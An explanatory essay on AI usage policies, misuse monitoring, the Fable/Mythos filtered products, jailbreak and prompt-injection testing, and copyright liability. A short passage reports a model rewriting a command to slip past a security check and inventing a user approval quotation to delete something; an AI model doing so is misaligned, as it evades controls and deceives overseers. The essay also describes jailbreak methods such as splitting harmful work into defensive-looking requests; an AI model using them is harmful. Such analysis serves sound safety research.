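Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. Twelve of these developers published the weights of their main models. He recorded every separate prohibited use line by line, which gave 127 categories. Anthropic's policy prohibited 69 of them, OpenAI's and Cohere's 46 each, and the start-up Writer's only 14.

The most common subjects were disinformation and harassment, each in 26 policies. Privacy, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Only nine policies mentioned political content, eight mentioned medical advice and seven mentioned weapons. The counts include only policies that named the use almost exactly. The nine developers whose policies didn't name harm to children were not permitting it, and a general ban on illegal activity would cover most of it. The wording still matters to a deployer that combines several companies'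 models, because it must follow all of their policies.

Since then, the two largest closed developers have moved from listing forbidden content towards regulating actions and customers. Anthropic, for example, sets conditions for machinery, and OpenAI requires approval for police work. OpenAI's changelog shows that it has brought back approval for a few kinds of customer, including services that pass on direct access to its models. In its early years, the company reviewed applications before they went live, and in early 2021 it ruled out all tools that generate tweets. It stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022 and replaced registration with monitoring two weeks later, shortly before it launched ChatGPT.

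Klyman's criticism of secrecy is less dated. He found that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use and rarely explain how they enforce their policies. He also warned that strict enforcement can shut out researchers. OpenAI now forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without permission, so outsiders may need either company's consent to check its safeguards.

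### Where policy and law part

These policies forbid many legal uses. In most countries, a couple can legally write an erotic story with Claude, and a candidate can legally draft a speech with ChatGPT. The clearest case is Anthropic's new ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, since such cruelty need not harm any person. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), the ban covers extreme, repeated abuse without any evident purpose, but not ordinary frustration or research on models. Anthropic adopted it while it studies whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally.

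Usage policies and laws on professional advice have moved closer together. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI updates usage policies* compares the providers' rules with new laws in California and other states that require licensed professionals to oversee AI in health care. A clinic that follows its provider's rules can still break such a law if it omits a notice to patients that the state requires. Anthropic warns that its requirements don't replace legal ones.

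Usage policies are less effective against unlawful use. Both companies prohibit crime, so a fraudster who uses their products breaches the contract as well as the law. The contract does little to deter someone who already risks prison, but it lets the provider close the account quickly, without proving a crime in court. The provider first has to notice the fraud, though, and a phishing email may look like any other email, while use of a downloaded model isn't visible to the provider at all.

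### "All lawful uses"

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, were in dispute over the gap between lawful and permitted uses. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. That autumn, according to SiliconANGLE, the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, an internal platform, but objected to a clause against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

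Anthropic's public policy would rule out much military work, including targeting software, but the company can agree different terms with government customers and had loosened its terms for national security. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later court opinion, describes the two remaining prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on surveillance. The department wanted both replaced with permission for all lawful uses.

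The Pentagon argued that a private company can't be allowed to dictate how the government uses its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. This argument has some merit, because in a democracy elected governments and courts normally decide what an army may do, and a commander would not want to discover a supplier's objections in the middle of an operation. Anthropic insisted on keeping its two exceptions. The argument for keeping them is that what counts as "lawful" can change. If Congress changed the law, or the department's lawyers interpreted it more permissively, an "all lawful uses" clause would permit more without anyone having to ask Anthropic.

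On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. ASIS's *Legal Report* records threats to label the company a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to make it remove its safeguards. Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump accused the company of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He and Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business.

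Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal powers. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. According to MeriTalk, she found that the government had violated free speech, due process and the law on how agencies must make decisions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reported that the department could still replace Claude with another supplier's product by lawful means, and planned to finish doing so by 30 September.

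In the other case, however, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the second designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the department had ample support for treating continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk. This designation is narrower than the first set of orders, restricting the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it on military work (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

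On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises its arguments, including that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that the department skipped the notice Congress required. The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

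Like Anthropic, OpenAI attaches conditions to military work. Its policy requires approval for national security uses, rules out mass domestic surveillance, and requires customers to preserve human judgement over the use of force. The general policy doesn't show what any particular contract permits.

A contract also governs only what the customer may ask for. If Anthropic had accepted the clause, Claude's safety training would have stayed the same, so the model might still have refused some newly permitted requests. That may be why the threat under the Defense Production Act targeted the safeguards as well as the terms.

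### Monitoring after the answer

AI companies discover most policy breaches, if at all, after the model has answered. A real-time filter has a fraction of a second to check one conversation, while a later review can take hours and compare thousands of conversations across many accounts. *Clio* (2024) describes an early system at Anthropic that groups conversations by subject while protecting users' privacy. The company used it to find coordinated abuse and to watch for unexpected problems during the launch of a new feature. Anthropic also looks for sudden jumps in an account's activity and follows hacker forums for signs of misuse.

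The difficulty is cost. To judge a conversation properly, a second model has to process all of it again together with long written rules. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a cheaper method that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude answers, the system adds a short hidden instruction asking it to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a compact report covering:

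- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- the reason for the assessment, in one sentence

Having Claude report on a conversation takes little extra computation because the servers still hold the results of processing that conversation, in a store called the KV cache. Only the instruction and the report need new processing. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article, puts the extra computation at under 2%, compared with almost a quarter for some separate safety models. The user sees neither the instruction nor the report, and 凤凰网 presents the monitoring as secret surveillance.

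Claude learned the task in two stages. First, the stronger Claude Mythos Preview studied the full rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. This training counted only errors in the assessment, so that Claude wouldn't also learn to write like the abusive users in the examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for, among other things, using a valid format, choosing the right category of harm and giving an urgency score close to Mythos Preview's.

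### What the 78% measures

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These results were judged against a stronger AI classifier that had received detailed instructions, so the 78% measures agreement between two AI systems. Misuse that both overlook doesn't count as a miss, but if the classifier wrongly calls a conversation harmful, Claude's correct decision not to flag it does. Claude also learned from a stronger model's assessments. If the classifier judges conversations in a similar way to that model, some of the agreement may be imitation.

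A 1% false-positive rate is also high for a rare event. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, as in the earlier example with a million requests, only about 7% of Claude's flags would be right, which is too few to justify banning people on that basis. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic instead groups the flags by organisation every night and sends its safety team the accounts with several serious flags in a day.

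Grouping flags by account helps separate honest users from harmful ones. If an honest account has 20 conversations a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a wrong flag, the chance of three or more wrong flags in a day is about 0.1%. An account with 20 harmful conversations would almost certainly reach three flags. But errors on one account often aren't independent. A toxicologist asks about poisons every day, and a model that wrongly flags the first question will probably wrongly flag the tenth.

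Larger models caught more violations. At the same 1% false-positive rate, the smallest of the four models tested caught about 16% and the largest 96%. The method also caught harms left out of the training examples. When Anthropic removed the examples of financial fraud, Claude still caught more than 80% of it. This is an advantage over a filter with fixed categories, because new scams appear before anyone has collected examples of them.

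### A model judging itself

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method is circular. A small separate filter may understand less, but the trick that fooled the main model has not also fooled the filter. If an attacker has talked Claude into helping, asking the same weights whether anything went wrong assumes that the question itself will undo the persuasion. In the earlier calculation with two safeguards, O'Shei expects a high ρ, with both safeguards failing on the same conversations.

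Anthropic's tests give this some support. When the company used self-assessment to block attacks in real time, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 gives a different explanation: attackers could see which wording triggered a block and rephrase it. The two explanations are compatible, and the second is a reason to hide the assessment from users.

Other evidence suggests that self-assessment can work. In the replays of the July 2026 incident and in CeSIA's tests of older models, models often did things that they called harmful when asked about them. A model can evidently judge a conversation better than it behaves in it, and self-assessment uses that difference. It would fail when the model's judgement is wrong too, as it was when Mythos 5 convinced itself that the maintainer was imaginary.

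To settle the matter, researchers would need to collect conversations in which a jailbreak succeeded and compare self-assessment with an independent filter on those alone. Outsiders can't do this because, as *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* points out, the leading companies don't give them access to their monitoring systems. Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as a preliminary check and one layer among several. O'Shei also expects companies to use it alongside fixed controls that no model can override.

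### Operations found and stopped

The best evidence that monitoring detects misuse comes from individual cases. In late 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign by suspected state-sponsored attackers, who had used Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, with Claude doing most of the work on its own. According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, criminal groups and hacktivists were by then running similar campaigns.

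Self-assessment has revealed cases that other methods missed. 凤凰网 describes a single API customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment also led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

Neither these cases nor counts of banned accounts can establish the rate of misuse or how many operations went unnoticed. Closing the account with 100,000 violations counts as one ban, as does closing an account with a single violation. The total can also rise because misuse grew, detection improved, or the same people kept coming back. The most useful number would be the share of known attacks that monitoring caught. Measuring it requires someone to plant test attacks or learn about real ones from their victims.

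Monitoring can also fail because some traffic never passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors who worked on Claude had used it without the bioweapon filters, and that anyone looking for misuse later had to go back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic conceded that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

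Claude Sonnet 5 then checked everything people had typed during the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, provided Sonnet 5 missed little, but while the gap lasted the contractors could bypass a safeguard that applied to every ordinary customer.

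### Vetted users

A provider can justify answering more requests if it knows who is making them. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, each with its own admission criteria, in which people with legitimate dual-use work can apply for adjusted safeguards. The cyber programme is meant for work such as testing a network with its owner's permission, which the usage policy allows but a real-time filter may block.

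OpenAI's policy allows exceptions case by case. The company considers the partner's identity, intended use, safeguards and commitments, and may ask for written terms. An exception covers only the approved partner and use. The policy also requires prior approval for any service that lets third parties use OpenAI's models directly, but not for an ordinary application that includes a model. Without that rule, people whom OpenAI had turned away could reach its models through a reseller that did not vet its customers. Anthropic likewise bans unauthorised resale and access from unsupported countries.

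Vetting takes time and intrudes on the privacy of honest applicants, and the engineer whose security check Claude had blocked complained about this. Applicants must give up special limits on data retention, which is especially awkward because the people who most need the exemption often handle confidential material. Anthropic sets this condition because it can't review conversations it has already deleted.

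People who aren't admitted to a verification programme can also end up worse off than before it existed. Suppose 1,000 people want help with attack code, and 10 of them are criminals. The programme admits 90% of the honest people and 10% of the criminals.

| Group | Honest | Criminal | Share who are criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before vetting | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| Admitted | 891 | 1 | 0.1% |
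| Not admitted | 99 | 9 | 8.3% |

The programme has sorted people well, and the provider can safely give the admitted group much more help. But anyone outside that group is now more likely to be a criminal. Before vetting, refusing everyone was better only if helping a criminal did more than 99 times as much harm as helping an honest person did good. For the people outside, the threshold is now 11 times. A provider that follows this reasoning will tighten its safeguards for the people outside, and 99 honest people will lose help they used to get. Large security firms have staff to fill in the forms, so those 99 are likely to be students, freelancers and people in countries whose documents the checks don't accept.

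## One model sold as two products: Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic offers Claude Fable to everyone and Claude Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted through its verification programmes. Both products run on identical weights, so they share the base model and all its fine-tuning. Any difference in their results on the same test must come from the layers around the model or from chance.

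### The June 2026 design

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, at the same price. Fable had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. If a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic argued that this is a far better experience than a refusal. That is probably true for a cleaning manager who asks for a list of dangerous mixtures, since answering doesn't require the company's strongest model.

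Anthropic first released Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and critical infrastructure providers. It also planned to give some biology researchers a different version of Mythos 5, with the biology and chemistry filters off but the cyber filters on.

Anthropic made Fable's filters broad on purpose. It had previously blocked only a narrow group of questions about biological weapons, but Mythos-class models then beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Fable sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the range of rerouted biology questions comically broad at times.

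The cyber filters worked well against undisguised requests. When Anthropic set them to block requests without a fallback, Fable made no progress on tests of offensive hacking. More than 1,000 hours of testing in an outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, though the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

According to Anthropic's early data, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. As with the weapons filters, they probably mostly interrupted people whose work is close to the blocked subjects, such as biologists. In that figure, a session with one rerouted request counts the same as a session with fifty. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the filters might block some benign requests at first.

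*Behold Mythos!* reports that even with the fallback on, Fable 5 scored four points higher than Opus 4.8 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. So on general tasks the filters didn't cancel the benefit of the stronger model.

### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard for a fourth subject, frontier AI development, which includes building systems to pretrain large models and designing AI chips. The safeguard would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on such requests and "not be visible to the user". Anthropic's reasoning was that recent models could speed up their own development, and it didn't want to help the companies most willing to break its terms of service.

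Secrecy makes a safeguard harder to get round, because a competitor who sees a notice knows to try a different wording. But it also makes every answer on the subject suspect. If an engineer follows Claude's advice and her training run fails, she can't tell whether the model made an ordinary mistake or the safeguard weakened the answer. If the safeguard wrongly targeted her request, she has nothing to report and no reason to ask another model. Outside testers may likewise mistake a deliberate limit for a lack of ability. Anthropic's hidden self-assessments do less of this damage because they leave the answer unchanged.

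Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible one within two days. In a changelog dated 11 June, it called the hidden design the "initial version". By September, the company was testing sending flagged requests about AI research to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. Users who know that a different model answered can take that into account when they judge the answer.

### A bypass and a wider margin

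Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both products for everyone. Vetted Mythos users lost access too, although the bypass concerned filters that Mythos didn't have.

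Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, identified the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. Every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do, so it contributed little to h(r,a). Anthropic and several partners have since proposed scoring jailbreaks partly on how much they let someone do beyond what existing tools allow, and this bypass would score low.

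Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Those extra blocks fall within what Anthropic calls a safety margin, a range of probably benign requests that the classifier blocks anyway. The margin gives some protection against disguised requests. Suppose rewording a dangerous request cuts its classifier score from 0.6 to 0.3. A filter that blocks everything above 0.5 would miss the reworded request. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch it, but would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

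In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls that some users thought Fable had become less intelligent when it returned in July. An outside benchmarking group reran its tests and found that the weights hadn't changed, but that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### Five points on a benchmark

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and published scores for both on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of 66 tasks that a model completes by typing commands. The tasks focus on subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and making graphics chips run faster. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, compared with 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for the older Fable 5.

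The launch page, which paddo quotes, attributes the gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to tasks on which "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened. paddo argues that the benchmark contains no cybersecurity, so the filters lowered Fable's score by about 8% by intervening in work they were never meant to affect. That is probably close to the truth, though the published list of subjects describes what the benchmark emphasizes and may not cover every task.

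The gap of 5.1 points could be due to chance. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so if the errors are independent, the gap is about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 20. The explanation on the launch page makes a real effect more likely, because Anthropic can see when its filters intervene. Among the June models, Mythos 5 also scored higher than Fable 5, at 45% compared with 42%.

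Estimating from the gap how often the filters intervened requires knowing how the benchmark treats an intervention. If an intervention scores zero and the affected tasks are of average difficulty, the filters must have stopped about 8% of attempts. If a fallback model instead takes over and solves 40% of those tasks, the share rises to about 24%. According to paddo, Anthropic gave Fable a zero for tasks where the filters intervened on two other benchmarks, which would overstate the loss for a user who gets a decent answer from Opus 4.8.

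In cybersecurity, the gap between the two products is large and intended. Anthropic gave its models known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to write working exploits. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials and Opus 5 in 131. Anthropic gives no such scores for Fable 5.1. Fable's filters fired consistently in all the cyber tests, so its results would be nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8.

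Attackers who disguise their requests are a harder test. The security company Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours but never obtained a working exploit from the model alone. In four sessions, it got exploits by splitting the work into requests that looked defensive or educational, then having a weaker model supply the critical steps. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that people can combine harmless answers to do harm. However, Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided, in which case Fable's answers added little.

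### Which model gave the bad answer

For the 5.1 release, Anthropic also tested Fable against prompt injection. It left the cyber and biology filters on, so flagged requests went to a fallback model, as they would in the real product. The results show which model was answering when an attack succeeded.

| Test | Share rerouted | Attacks that succeeded | Successes against a fallback model | Successes against Fable 5.1 |
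|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks on several kinds of agent | 23% | 0.07% | 1 of 1,653 attempts | 4 of 5,471 attempts |
| Coding, older attacker | 95% | 9.26% | All | 0 of 369 requests |
| Coding, stronger attacker | About 64% | 56.87% | All | 0 of 2,826 requests |
| Operating a computer | 10% | 0.07% | 1 | 1 |
| Using a web browser | 16% | 2.64% | 21 | 8 |

*Results from Anthropic, without its separate defences against prompt injection. The attackers in the coding tests are automated programs made by Gray Swan.*

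In the browser test, about 121 of the 1,100 attack attempts went to Opus 4.8, and 20 of those succeeded (around 17%). Fable answered about 924, of which eight succeeded (0.9%). paddo concludes that the safeguard has become the weakest point because it sends the most dangerous-looking traffic to a less robust model.

That conclusion is plausible, but the table can't prove it. The filter reroutes the requests that look most like hacking, and these may also contain the strongest attacks, so Fable might have done worse on them than on the ones it kept. The attackers may also have had an advantage against the fallback, because Gray Swan trained its older attacker on earlier Claude models, and Anthropic created the browser attacks by testing them on Opus 4.7, a close relative of Opus 4.8. On the benchmark of known attacks, Fable and the fallback did about equally well.

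Anthropic could have settled the question by running the same attacks on Mythos 5.1 with the cyber filters off and counting how many succeeded in the scenarios that Fable had rerouted. It ran the prompt injection tests only on Fable because most people use that version.

The attackers in the coding tests could practise on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, so their high success rates are not estimates of what happens to ordinary users. Anthropic's classifiers, which look for injected instructions in the results of tool calls, cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%, the lowest for any model tested with this protection. In the browser test, no attack succeeded with all of Anthropic's defences on.

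### How a fallback can help and hurt

Anthropic found a similar side effect in its alignment audit, in which AI investigators try to draw a model into harmful or deceptive behaviour. Fable 5.1 with fallbacks scored slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. The cyber filters still had their intended effect, since Mythos, which ran without them, was slightly more willing to help with forbidden hacking.

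The two results are compatible because rerouting a request changes both the chance of a harmful answer and the damage that such an answer does. Let m₁ be the chance that the main model gives a harmful answer to a flagged request, and h₁ the average harm if it does. Let m₂ and h₂ be the same quantities for the fallback. Rerouting reduces expected harm only if

m₂h₂ < m₁h₁

In an example with invented numbers, a user asks for help hacking into a bank. Mythos helps 5% of the time and does 100 units of damage when it does, an average of 5 units per request. Opus 4.8 helps 20% of the time, but it is worse at hacking and does only 10 units of damage, an average of 2. Rerouting the request from Mythos to Opus 4.8 cuts the expected harm by more than half, even though harmful answers become four times as common. An audit that mainly measures how often a model helps would record the increase in harmful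 answers but miss the drop in expected harm.

An injected instruction to email the staff list to a stranger requires no hacking skill, so the damage is 100 units whichever model obeys. If the chance of obeying is again 5% for the stronger model and 20% for the fallback, rerouting raises the expected harm from 5 to 20 units. Falling back to a less capable model therefore gives good protection against users who need the stronger model's skill, but none against an attacker who needs only an obedient agent, and it increases the expected harm from such an attacker if the fallback is easier to fool.

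Anthropic makes a similar point about its audit, noting that at scores this low, the measures of misuse mostly reflect a willingness to give slight help, and that the fallback models may be less able to do serious damage. The products also differed in two ways during the comparison. Mythos ran without the cyber filters, and its other filters could only block it when they fired, while Fable's conversations continued with another model, which then had more chances to misbehave. Some of the difference in scores may come from continuing the conversation after a flag. A product that ended the conversation would probably do better on the audit but frustrate more honest users.

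A provider could also choose a fallback model for its resistance to attacks. In the older attacker's coding test, Claude Sonnet 5 triggered no rerouting and let through 0.3% of the attacks, compared with 9.26% for Fable with its fallback. For a coding agent that reads untrusted files, a model that is hard to fool may be a safer fallback than the next most capable one, though it would probably give less useful answers to some of the harmless requests that the filter catches by mistake.

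Layers can also affect how the main model behaves. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model worked around restrictions to finish a task in under 0.01% of its outputs. In one case, a faulty security check was blocking routine commands, so Fable rewrote a command to stop the check from recognising it. Another layer, which reviews tool calls, blocked the rewritten command. In a second case, Fable needed the user's approval to delete something, so it supplied a quotation the user had never written. A check that relies on the model to report a user's consent can fail in this way, so the product should get approval directly from the user.

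### Looser filters since the summer

By the time Fable 5.1 launched, Anthropic had replaced the cyber filters that caused the Terminal-Bench gap. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports 60% fewer false positives for cybersecurity, and paddo reports that the biology filters flagged benign questions 85% less often.

These percentages don't give the remaining error rate, since nobody outside Anthropic knows how many harmless requests the old filters caught. Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 as it was at launch, before the July classifier added more false positives, so people who used Fable in July may have noticed a larger improvement. The filters still trigger more often than those on Opus 5, because Fable is better at hacking and Anthropic has kept a wider safety margin.

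The company also changed what it wants to block. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which most users receive. Defenders usually have the source code of their own products, while attackers often have only the compiled version. So s, the share of people who mean harm in the earlier inequality for refusing everyone, is lower for requests about source code. The rule will be wrong in some cases, because anyone can download open-source code and some defenders have to examine compiled software they bought. But the filter can detect whether code is compiled without having to infer the user's intentions.

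Access to Mythos widened more slowly. Mythos 5.1 was available only to US companies and individuals in Anthropic's trusted access programmes, according to MacRumors (2026). Life scientists got access first, and Anthropic promised to add cyber defenders soon.

Anthropic also lets more customers benefit from the less restricted model without giving them direct access to it. Claude Security, which is available to all Enterprise customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. The product limits the task instead of vetting each user, so a customer can get a list of flaws in its own software but can't ask Mythos to attack somebody else's. Claude Security is therefore a third product built on the same weights, with its own mix of uses.

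Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both verification programmes as recently expanded, and organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can now apply to use Mythos. The models are up to 30% faster than version 5.1. They cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than before. Lower prices will probably raise q, the number of requests, for both harmless and harmful uses. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) confirms that the two products still share one model and that Mythos has looser safeguards mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

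### Same weights, different users

The names Fable and Mythos can mean different set-ups, even within Anthropic's own tests. In its tests of harmful conversations, Anthropic switched off the production filters for both. There, "Mythos 5.1" means the model without a system prompt, and "Fable 5.1" means the model with the claude.ai prompt. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time without the prompt and 94% with it. A reader who assumed the names referred to the filters would credit the filters with an improvement that came from the system prompt.

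Comparing the two products in real use is harder still, because their users differ. Suppose one in 1,000 requests to Fable is harmful and its safeguards stop 95% of those, while one in 100,000 requests to Mythos is harmful and its safeguards stop half. If each product receives a million requests, Fable gives 50 harmful answers and Mythos gives five. Mythos looks ten times safer despite its much weaker safeguards, because vetting has kept out most of the dangerous users. Their usefulness is just as hard to compare, since people who apply for Mythos tend to have work that Fable's filters would interrupt.

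Anthropic could run two experiments to measure how much the filters hinder honest experts. It could give a random half of its vetted users Fable for a few weeks and measure how much less they got done. It could also run Fable's classifiers on Mythos traffic without acting on the results, and have staff review a sample of the flags to estimate the error rate. Most of the flags would probably be false positives, because the users have been vetted. Anthropic can't give Mythos to a random sample of the public to find out how much harm the filters prevent, so it would still have to rely on hired attackers and the misuse it happens to catch to estimate how many attacks they prevent among everyone else.

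## Courts: when the product around the model decides liability

Fable and Mythos run on the same weights, so a court that looked only at the weights would have to treat them alike, while one that looked at what users get from each product might treat them differently. Judges have used both approaches, depending on the country and the kind of claim.

### Technology with lawful and unlawful uses

US copyright law has dealt for decades with products that people can use lawfully or unlawfully. The main question is when a company is liable for someone else's infringement, which lawyers call secondary liability. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony, the maker of the Betamax video recorder, because people could copy television programmes with it. The US Supreme Court ruled that selling the recorder did not make Sony liable for unlawful copying, because the recorder also had substantial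 lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later.

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), two companies distributed file-sharing software that also had lawful uses. The Court held that a jury could still find them liable because they had encouraged people to infringe. They had advertised to users of earlier infringing services, declined to build filters, and earned more money as use of the software grew. The Court added that failing to prevent infringement would not by itself make them liable.

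The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) applied these rules to an internet provider. Over about two years, a company working for the record labels sent Cox 163,148 notices about infringement on its customers' connections. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but permanently cut off only 32 customers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to the infringement. Seven held that a provider is liable on this ground only if it intended people to use its service to infringe, which can be proved by showing either that it induced the infringement or that it offered a service tailored to it.

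| Evidence | *Sony* | *Grokster* | *Cox* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and other safeguards | Not needed if the product has substantial lawful uses | Their absence can support other evidence of intent | Not required; Cox's warnings and suspensions counted against inducement |
| Marketing | Matters little if the claim rests only on selling the product | Promoting infringement can prove inducement | Same as *Grokster*; the labels had no such evidence |
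| Knowledge of misuse | Knowing that some buyers will infringe is not enough | Not enough by itself | Not enough, even after repeated notices about particular connections |

*How three kinds of evidence matter for contributory copyright liability under US law.*

Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, concludes that the majority seems to have rejected an older test, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability. That could affect pending AI cases. In April 2025 a federal judge in New York let newspapers pursue a contributory claim against OpenAI, partly because they had plausibly alleged that it knew its users were infringing. After *Cox*, the newspapers would need evidence that OpenAI intended its users to infringe.

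A general chatbot easily passes the *Sony* test, but a product built on it may not. Suppose a small company fine-tunes a model until it does little except recite one publisher's novels, and advertises it as a way to avoid buying them. That company has probably tailored its product to infringement and induced users to infringe. The developer of the original model has done neither, even if the model's weights already contained the novels.

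Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026) predicts profound implications for a wide range of online businesses. The protection the ruling gives AI companies has large gaps, however. Cox only carried data between other people's computers, while a chatbot produces the text itself, so a copyright owner can argue that the AI company made the copy and is directly liable. The justices also didn't rule on vicarious liability, which applies when a company profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. An AI provider that checks every conversation and can close any account has some ability to supervise its users. Its best defence may be that it earned no direct financial benefit from the infringement, an argument that worked for Cox in the lower court.

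### What an AI company knows

Outside copyright, US courts often ask whether a company aided and abetted someone else's wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected such a claim against social media companies over an Islamic State attack, and in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), it rejected one against gun makers over sales to Mexican cartels. Knowing that some customers were criminals was not enough. The plaintiff usually has to identify a specific wrong that the company meant to help with.

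Justice Sotomayor, writing for herself and Justice Jackson, would have used the same test in *Cox*. In her view, Cox was not liable because it knew which connection someone had used to infringe but not who that person was. The infringer could have been anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

An AI provider often knows much more than Cox did. It has the account and the whole conversation, and if it uses a system like Anthropic's self-assessment, it may also have a written note that the request looked harmful. If staff read that note and let the user carry on, the provider's position looks much worse than Cox's. This still would not prove intent, because the staff might have thought the note was wrong. But a court could ask about one identified person and plan, which was not possible in *Cox*.

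### Copies in the weights and copies in the answers

A model can memorise some of the lyrics, books and pictures it was trained on. Three rulings from 2025 differ on how much this matters.

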